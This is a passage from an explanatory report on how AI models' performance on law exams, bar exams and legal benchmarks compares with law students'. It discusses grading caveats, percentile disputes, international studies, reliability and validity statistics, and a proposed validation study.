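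The professors had explanations for two of o3's lowest grades. In Administrative Law, where it got a B, o3 applied *Chevron*, a case under which courts had for forty years generally accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, which was not in o3's training data. One of the two B+ grades was in Secured Transactions, a course on loans backed by property, where the professors had forgotten to give o3 a key part of the exam instructions.

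The missing instructions were a flaw in the experiment, so that grade should probably not count. But the students in Administrative Law had to know about *Loper Bright*, and o3 didn't know about it, so its B can fairly be compared with their grades, even if it underrates o3's reasoning. This is also a drawback of testing models with exams too new for them to have memorised, since they may not know the latest law either.

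The grading in 2025 was not fully blind, and knowing that an answer came from o3 could have raised or lowered its grade. In their conclusion, the professors planned a stricter version in which the registrar would paste the model's answers into the normal exam software and the model would add occasional spelling mistakes, as hurried students do. They also planned to give the model the syllabus or a list of cases, along with any relevant new decisions.

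### Has progress levelled off?

The Maryland professors suggest that model performance on law exams may have plateaued. GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 on their exams, although it is newer and had more computing time for each answer. They think it arguably did worse, after allowing for the explanations of o3's two lowest grades. They also point to similar plateaus on other legal benchmarks, but concede that the pattern may be noise in a small sample.

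On a common grade-point scale, an A+ is worth 4.33, an A 4.00, an A- 3.67, a B+ 3.33 and a B 3.00. The eight grades for o3 add up to 30.33 points and GPT-5.5's to 31.33. GPT-4-turbo's nine grades average 2.70.

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5.5 | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of A+ grades | 3 | 2 | o3 |
| Number of grades of A- or higher | 5 | 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| Lowest grade | B | B+ | GPT-5.5 |
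| Average of all eight | 3.79 | 3.92 | GPT-5.5 |
| Average after dropping o3's two explained grades | 4.00 | 3.92 | o3 |

If the missing minus sign belongs to the group of three instead, GPT-5.5's average is 3.88, still higher than o3's. GPT-5.5's lead would be wider at a school that counts an A+ as 4.00, because o3's average depends more on A+ grades.

The last row of the table favours o3 partly because it drops low grades only for o3. Without its two lowest grades, GPT-5.5 would average 4.06. Perhaps nothing went wrong on those exams and the grades should stand, but researchers look harder for an explanation when a result disappoints them, so they are less likely to investigate an A- than a B.

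These differences are all too small to settle the question. The averages differ by 0.13, which is a total of one grade point across eight exams, so an A for o3 in Administrative Law would have made them equal. If we treat each set of eight grades as a sample, the margin of error for that difference is about 0.5 at the 95% level. Each grade also depends on one professor's judgement.

A grade on a curve also depends on the class a model is compared with. If the students of 2026 were better prepared than those of 2025, perhaps because they had used AI to study, the same answer would earn a lower grade. The highest grade is an A+, so an exam answer slightly better than the best student's and one far better would get the same grade. But GPT-5.5 scored below an A+ on most of the exams, so this limit can't be the main reason for its grades.

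The evidence from LegalBench, the set of short legal tasks, is mixed. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) lists scores of 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, 83.8% for o3 and 86.5% for GPT-5.5, so the second gain was nearly as large as the first. But most of the second gain came with GPT-5, which came out between o3 and GPT-5.5 and scores 86.0%. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 87.0% and Claude Fable 5 scores about two points higher than GPT-5.5. These newer models may also do better on law exams, but LegalBench has no student scores, and the Maryland series has no grades for models newer than GPT-5.5.

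Better prompts might also raise the grades. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity* that the Minnesota and Maryland results come from very simple prompting, and that an enterprising student would supply the casebook, syllabus and class notes. In the one Maryland trial of this idea, o3 did slightly worse with a professor's full 70,000 words of notes than without them. The trial covered only one exam, and a well-chosen extract from the notes might have helped.

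### Students and models in Australia, Thailand and India

American grades don't show whether the comparison holds under other legal systems. In *I got generative AI to attempt an undergraduate law exam*, from Australia's University of Wollongong, the law lecturer Armin Alimardani describes adding ten AI-generated scripts to those of 225 students who took a criminal law final in 2023. To disguise them, Alimardani copied the AI answers by hand into official exam booklets under invented names. None of the five tutors who marked the scripts suspected that any came from an AI.

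The three-hour exam asked students to assess a case study and the chances of a successful prosecution, then write a short essay and some short answers. Alimardani generated five of the AI scripts by pasting in the questions without further guidance. Three of these failed and two barely passed, and on average they beat only 4.3% of the students, or about ten people. For the other five, Alimardani added detailed prompts and relevant legal material. These scored 50%, 51.7%, 60%, 73.3% and 78%, against a student average of 66%, and on average beat 39.9% of the class.

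The help clearly mattered, but it combined instructions with legal content, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which made the difference. The AI scripts did well on the essay but poorly on the questions that required detailed legal analysis. The experiment, which Alimardani also published as the journal article *Generative artificial intelligence vs. law students*, used GPT-4, an older GPT model and Google's Bard. InnovationAus' *Aussie study casts doubt on OpenAI benchmarks* notes that Alimardani was a consultant at OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the poor results reflect a wish to embarrass the company.

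In a more recent Thai experiment, reported in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), examiners marked essays by 42 students and eight models on the same bar-exam questions, without knowing which were which. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30 and the students 12.04, both below the conventional pass mark of 15. The best student scored 21, and the two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 20.

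The models' higher average is misleading because two models with 20 points pulled it up. The other six averaged about 10.8, and five of the eight scored no higher than the median student, who got 11.5. Whether AI beats Thai students therefore depends on the model, and a study that tested only one could have reached either conclusion.

The models scored at least as high as the students' average on two questions that mostly rewarded matching the facts to established doctrine. On other questions, models that covered only one side of a legal distinction lost most of the credit.

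*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), an Indian study, found a sharper contrast between formats. It compared models with the published scores of top candidates, a much higher standard than a typical student. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat these candidates on every objective exam, by an average of 14 points on an entrance test for postgraduate law and 20 to 25 points on two exams for judges in Delhi. On written papers from an exam for advocates at the Supreme Court, which lawyers marked, its combined scores were 9 to 50 points below the human scores.

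At Minnesota, ChatGPT had done relatively better on essays than on multiple choice. This contrast is a reason not to assume that one format is always easier for a model, although the models, exams and human comparison groups all differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable. A model that has learned more law and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes may improve quickly on multiple choice without getting much better at deciding what to include in a long answer.

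Another Indian paper, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), covers both AI systems and law students, but only the AI systems were tested on legal cases. Three systems gave verdicts in 60 contract-law cases and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15% and Meta AI in 31.7%. The 380 students only answered a survey about their use of AI, including how often they checked its citations, so nobody knows whether they would have been more accurate or less overconfident than the systems.

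### What a whole exam tests

Unlike most of the smaller tests, a final exam requires students to find the issues, recall the rules and decide how many words each point deserves. ChatGPT could state the law of negligence accurately and still come last in Torts, because much of the credit was for things that a question about the elements of negligence would not test.

An exam also tests whether a student can leave out irrelevant points. In one Employee Benefits essay, the main issue was whether the federal statute ERISA allowed the remedy the plaintiff wanted. ChatGPT never discussed this issue and instead wrote about other kinds of claims that the facts did not support. A LegalBench question about the remedy would have pointed the model to the right issue.

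Law exams partly measure writing speed, which has little to do with law. According to Sag, professors include more issues than anyone can cover in the time, which rewards fast writers. In a study that Sag cites, law students typed between 21 and 108 words a minute. One of Sag's students, who had double time, would have written 6,000 words without the 1,500-word limit. A model can write 6,000 words in minutes. If the professor gives points for every correct statement and deducts none for errors, part of a model's lead over students may come from its speed. The Constitutional Law and Torts exams at Minnesota had strict word limits, which remove most of that advantage.

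The final grade combines all these things, and the separate skills can't be worked out from it. Suppose an Elm Park exam has 50 points for applying the statute and 50 for arguing from *Lowe* and *Ortiz*. A script with 45 and 25 points gets the same grade as one with 25 and 45. Publishing the points for each question would help, but many answers use both skills at once. For example, the best argument about the mobility-aid exception uses *Ortiz* to interpret the statute, and a professor who gives that paragraph eight points out of ten has no reason to record how many were for each skill.

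Even within statutory work, a model can do well on one question and badly on another. On the Employee Benefits exam, ChatGPT beat the class average on a short question about ERISA's highly technical rules on prohibited transactions. On a question about an employee's right to stay in a company health plan, it missed that the employer was too small for the requirement to apply. Its B- on the exam and its rank of 18th out of 19 do not show either result.

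Course titles are an equally poor guide. In the United States, Secured Transactions is largely a course about a statute, while constitutional law relies heavily on court decisions. But o3 got a B+ in Secured Transactions because the professors had left out part of the exam instructions, so its top grade in constitutional law doesn't show that it was better at arguing from cases than at applying statutes.

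## Why is it hard to validate these tests against student performance?

Law-school grades show where a model ranks in a class, but not whether the exam ranks students sensibly or whether a model that earns an A can do the other things teachers expect of an A student. Specialists in educational testing can check both if they have scores from many students on the same questions, but for most legal exercises nobody has collected them.

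### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it would rank people in much the same order with different questions of the same kind or a different marker. It has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Its predictive validity is how well its scores predict performance elsewhere, such as the quality of the memos a student later writes for a law firm.

A reliable test can still be invalid. A typing test, for example, would rank a class in nearly the same order every week, but the ranking would be of little use for identifying who can apply a statute. Reliability is still necessary, because a test can't predict anything well if too much of each score is luck.

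To validate a test for students, researchers look for patterns in how scores correlate. The two main patterns, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), are that measures of the same ability correlate (convergent validity) and that they correlate more with one another than with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). Students' marks on statutory exercises should therefore correlate more with their marks on other statutory exercises than with their marks on analogical ones. If they don't, the workbook's exercise types may be useful for arranging chapters but not represent separate abilities.

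Even if a test passes these checks for students, it may be misleading when given to a model, because the same score may not mean the same thing for both. Showing that it does takes separate evidence, which is harder to get.

### How reliable are seven exercises?

The formula for the reliability of several markers, k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), also gives the reliability of several exercises. Here k is the number of exercises and r is the correlation between students' scores on any two of them. Estimating r requires scores from many students, so its value for Peoples's seven workbook exercises is unknown. The table shows the reliability for three plausible values of r.

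| Correlation between two exercises | Two exercises | Seven exercises | Thirty exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

If r is 0.2, seven exercises have a reliability of 0.64, and it would take 16 to reach 0.8 and 36 to reach 0.9. Peoples's seven exercises cover three kinds of reasoning, and the two analogical ones alone would have a reliability of only 0.33, far too low to tell who is good at analogy. The formula assumes that all the exercises measure the same ability about equally well, so it is at best a rough guide to a mixed set.

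Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If real differences between people contribute a variance of 4 and luck contributes 1, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. In a class whose abilities are half as spread out, the same questions have a reliability of only 0.5, because the real variance drops to 1. This matters a good deal in law schools, which admit students with similar grades and test scores. The same seven exercises might rank five very unequal AI systems fairly well but be nearly useless for ranking forty classmates.

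### Why good student scores are scarce

Workbook exercises are for practice, and teachers usually discuss the answers in class without recording marks, so nobody can look up how many first-year students get one of Hill and Vukadin's Skilled exercises right. Researchers sometimes make the problem worse by changing the questions, as Fan and colleagues did with the Zurich multiple-choice exams.

This validation is easier in medicine. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, a study of three German medical licensing exams, used data on the share of students who answered each question correctly. Students averaged 76%, while GPT-4 answered 796 of 937 questions correctly, or 85%. The researchers had to drop questions with images, which the models could not read at the time, but they could use the student scores to check that this hadn't made the exams noticeably easier or harder.

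When law students have taken the same test as a model, the groups have often been small. The Employee Benefits class at Minnesota had 19 students. If a model beats about half of a class that size, its percentile among similar students could plausibly be from 28 to 72. For a class of 75, the range is still about 39 to 61.

Students who volunteer for an experiment may not be typical of their class, since they may be more confident, more interested in AI or shorter of money. Those who get nothing for a good answer may not try very hard, which would make the model look better by comparison.

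Time limits change scores too, and researchers rarely report them. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one of their reports stated how long people had. On the Uniform Bar Exam, a two-day licensing test used by many American states, candidates get 1 minute and 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question and 30 minutes for each essay. Models don't have these limits. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), Katz, Bommarito and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the parts of each essay question one at a time, with light edits, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Candidates get the whole question at once and have to decide how to divide the 30 minutes.

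Closed-book rules are even harder to apply equally to students and models. They limit students to what they remember, but can't remove what a model learned in training. Giving both all the law they need reduces the gap, though a model may still have an advantage if it has seen similar problems.

American federal privacy law generally stops schools from releasing identifiable student records without consent, and removing names may not be enough in a class of 19, where classmates know who came first. Researchers may be able to use students' answers but not publish them, so others can't re-mark them.

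Schools have plenty of letter grades, but most are curved, so researchers can't combine the Maryland and Minnesota grades into a larger sample. Professors could link the classes by giving both a few of the same questions and grading the answers to one standard. If one class averaged 6 out of 10 on the shared questions and the other averaged 7, researchers would have some idea of how the two curves compare.

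### One bar-exam score, several percentiles

The choice of comparison group can matter more than the model's performance. Katz and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, well above the 270 that is enough to pass in most states that use it. OpenAI described the result as "around the top 10% of test takers" (quoted in Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024, *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*). An early draft of the study by Katz and colleagues also put the score close to the 90th percentile.

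The organisation that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles, so people estimate them from other sources. GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure matches a chart for a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the February exam failed in July, and repeat takers tend to score lower. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at MIT, argued that GPT-4 belonged near the 68th percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

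| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last overall entry is a range because Martínez gives both figures. The last two rows are less certain than the July row because Martínez calculated them from published averages and pass rates, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

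Removing the people who failed lowers GPT-4's percentile because it outscored all of them. Suppose 30 of every 100 first-time takers fail. If GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including those 30, it outscores 32 of the 70 who pass, or 46%.

NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reports that Martínez considers first-time takers the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the percentile is meant to describe GPT-4's standing among lawyers. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress. The February group is hard to defend as representative of test takers in general. But whether GPT-4 passed doesn't depend on the comparison group, and even the last row compares it only with people on the day they qualified, not with lawyers who have practiced for ten years.

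The written percentiles are also uncertain because they depend on unofficial marking. Two of the researchers marked GPT-4's essays together, using published examples of good answers. Official markers have detailed guidelines and first practise on a shared set of 30 essays. If GPT-4's essays deserved nine points fewer, its written score would fall from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July takers, and from the 15th to below the 5th among people who passed.

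Scores also depend on the prompt. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct compared with the original 75.7%, but a bare request to answer the question gave 70.9% and a prompt with sample questions and answers gave 79.5%. Among first-time takers, those last two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found a similar effect on law-school exams, where GPT-4 performed like a mediocre student with basic prompts but beat the average student with the best ones. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the best result gives the model extra attempts that a student, who sits the exam once, doesn't get.

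### Does the same score mean the same thing for a model?

Licensing boards use bar-exam questions because they assume that people who can answer them can also do related work that the exam doesn't test. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this assumption is doubtful for people and unfounded for language models. They say the exam puts too much weight on knowledge of the law, which is what models are good at.

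A student who can list the elements of negligence has probably been to class, read the cases and argued about a few of them, so the list is a fair sign of other skills. A model may produce the same list without those skills because its training text contains thousands of copies, as ChatGPT's Torts exam at Minnesota suggests.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the term measurement invariance for what a fair comparison requires. In a simple version, a person's score on one question is

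score = a + b × ability + noise.

Here a is how easy the question is for someone of baseline ability, and b is how strongly the score depends on ability. Both must be the same for students and models for their scores to be comparable. If a is higher for models, their scores on a Torts question will overstate their ability. If b is close to zero for models, their scores are a poor guide to their ability, even if the question works well for students.

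Legal exercises give direct evidence about the tasks they contain, so Sühr and colleagues go too far, at least for these exercises, when they conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones. An answer that correctly explains why the slow-device exception doesn't cover Dana's scooter is a good answer whoever wrote it. Researchers need more evidence to draw conclusions from that answer about the writer's ability or about untested work.

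One check is whether the same questions are hard for models and students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes how to do this by treating a group of models as a class, working out each question's difficulty from their mistakes, and comparing it with the difficulty for real students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarises earlier results from other subjects. Models often preserve much of the students' order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. They are worse at matching the actual level of difficulty. On a Brazilian school exam with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were.

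The bar exam allows a rough check against student performance. Katz and colleagues list GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy beside student averages from the exam organisation's study platform.

| Subject | GPT-4 | Student average |
|---|---|---|
| Civil procedure | 61.1% | 59% |
| Torts | 64.9% | 71% |
| Constitutional law | 69.4% | 72% |
| Real property | 79.7% | 65% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 81.1% | 71% |
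| Evidence | 85.2% | 65% |
| Contracts | 88.1% | 70% |

Civil procedure was the hardest subject for both the students and GPT-4, but constitutional law, the students' best subject, was GPT-4's third worst. The correlation between their average scores across the seven subjects is about 0.25, or about −0.5 without civil procedure. Seven averages are too few to support a conclusion, and each subject contains both easy and hard questions, so checking the tests against student performance requires student scores for each question.

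Testers can also check single questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, 2025). If the groups are law students and models, the models might do far better on a question about a famous case than their other answers would predict. Testers could then remove that question or report it separately.

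The other check is whether models' scores on different questions rise and fall together as students' scores do. Students who do well on one statutory exercise should tend to do well on another, and researchers can test whether the same is true of models. This requires a sensible sample of models, and it isn't clear what that would be. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) leaves out two standard statistics for this reason. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a handful of originals, so counting them all would treat many closely related models as independent.

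Large models trained on more text tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. In a group of models of different sizes, this alone might make statutory and analogical scores correlate almost perfectly. The test would then seem to measure a general legal ability when it might only be measuring model size.

### Two trials with unaided students

Two recent experiments collected work that law students produced without AI. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) recruited upper-level students for the first, which they report in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan each did six tasks, such as emailing a client, writing a memo and analysing a complaint. They did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent, a legal research tool, in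 random combinations. The researchers graded the results for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

That should have produced 254 pieces of unaided work, or about 42 for each task. Students did better with AI on four of the six tasks. Their marks rose by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

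The second trial, at Minnesota, had about 100 second- and third-year students, all working on one unfamiliar topic: restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* gives the schedule:

1. Students had 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo on the rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. They had 10 minutes for six multiple-choice questions, without the sources or AI.
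3. They had 60 minutes to apply the rule to new facts, with their own first memo but no AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

Students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the third task, when nobody had AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. AI apparently helped students understand the rule, and they kept that understanding.

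Only the group without AI is suitable as a student baseline. The others wrote their second memos unaided, but they had AI-assisted notes in front of them. The time limit also affected the baseline. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader suggested that the unaided students hadn't had time to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the sources ran to under 5,000 words, that 75 minutes had been adequate in a trial run, and that the unaided students used 69.46 minutes on average. But nobody could take more than 75 minutes, so an average that close to the limit suggests many students worked right up to it. The researcher accepted that some would have done better with more time.

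The two trials don't validate a benchmark and weren't designed to. Both compared students who had access to AI with students who didn't, and neither tested a model working alone. Because the tasks were new, the unaided students' scores can't serve as a baseline for SARA, LegalBench or Peoples's exercises. The second trial also covered only one legal topic, so a student who found it confusing would do badly on all the tasks.

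The second trial could still help with the first half of the problem. The same unaided students answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a memo on the same rule, so their scores could show how well one predicts the other. But with about 50 students, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.61, which is too wide to distinguish a nearly useless predictor from a good one.

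### Testing usefulness directly

Validating these tests against student performance may be unnecessary. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, one of the researchers behind the first trial argues that what matters is "whether lawyers using AI outperform comparable lawyers who do not". A law firm can test that without knowing how a first-year student would have scored. Kapoor and colleagues also want lawyers to help design evaluations that resemble actual legal work, and think researchers may learn more from watching lawyers use the tools than from another exam.

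The Minnesota trial supports this view because its results could not have been inferred from Gemini's own exam scores. When all the students revised their memos with Gemini, the weaker memos often improved, but some of the strongest got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their writing less precise.

Professors can also judge answers directly, without student scores. In the Stanford study of contracts questions, professors decided which answers would help students most. Reuters' *AI "beats" law professors in Stanford tutoring study* names the AI systems as Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. A benchmark that only ranks models against one another can work without people at all. Sühr and colleagues, despite their doubts, accept that such rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test with new questions, even though the percentages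 change.

Direct tests also have limits, since each shows only what one tool did for one group of people on a few tasks, and tools change quickly. Midwest Frontier AI points out that Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with a newer model before the Minnesota study came out in April 2026. Direct tests also don't show why a tool helped, so they are a poor basis for predicting how it will do on an unfamiliar statute. Only student scores can support the claim that a model reasons as well as a law student.

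### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would have students and models do the same short exercises and then the same longer piece of legal work.

Teachers write 48 new exercises, 16 each for rules, cases and statutes, and keep them private. Half of the exercises use invented law. Each one includes all the law it requires and has a word limit, so a good memory and fast typing help little. The teachers also write six longer assignments, each requiring a memo to a supervising lawyer based on a file of documents.

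The sample is 300 students from six law schools that differ in selectivity. It includes both first-year and upper-level students, because a strong model may outscore every beginner and leave nobody to compare it with. Recruiting whole classes, with pay or course credit, reduces the bias from relying on volunteers. Each student does 12 exercises, four of each type, at 30 minutes each, and one of the long assignments in 90 minutes. The total is seven and a half hours, which could be split into three sessions. A random third of the students get 50% more time, to show how much the time limit affects scores.

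Each exercise would then have 75 student answers. If scores on any two exercises correlate at 0.2, a student's combined score on their 12 exercises has a reliability of 0.75, which is enough to be useful.

Twelve models each complete all the exercises and all six memos three times, with the same instructions that students receive. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends that people also see any worked examples in the prompt. The researchers choose the prompts in advance, using other exercises, so they can't pick whichever prompt gives the best results.

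The markers receive the student and model scripts shuffled together and in the same format. Two law teachers mark each script independently, using a rubric written for that exercise and a fixed scale instead of a curve. With 3,900 student scripts and 1,944 model scripts, at 15 minutes per script for each marker, this takes about 2,900 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work for each of 20 markers. A model judge could reduce the markers' work later, once researchers had checked it against these marks.

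The first analysis uses only the students' results. It tests whether their exercise marks predict their memo marks, and whether marks on statutory exercises predict marks on other statutory exercises better than they predict marks on analogical ones. With 300 students, a correlation of 0.4 would have an interval of about 0.3 to 0.5, much narrower than with 50 students. If the students consented, the researchers could also follow their legal writing grades and their supervisors' ratings over the next year.

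The second analysis compares how difficult the exercises were for students and for models. The researchers rank the 48 exercises by how badly each group did, then check how well the two rankings agree, separately for each type of exercise.

The third question is whether a score means the same thing for students and models. Suppose students who average 7 out of 10 on the exercises average 6.5 on the memos. If a model also gets 7 on the exercises but only 4.5 on the memos, its exercise score overstates how well it writes memos. If its memos earn about 6.5, a 7 means much the same for the model as for a student, at least for this kind of work. This check compares each model with the students, not with other models, so nobody has to decide what a representative sample of models would be.

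The published results should include the details that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires for a human baseline. These include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, how long the participants had to complete the test, and any important differences between their test and the models'.

The models in the study would soon be out of date, but the student scores would stay useful for much longer. As long as the exercises were kept private, researchers could give them to each new model and mix its answers with a sample of old student scripts for marking.
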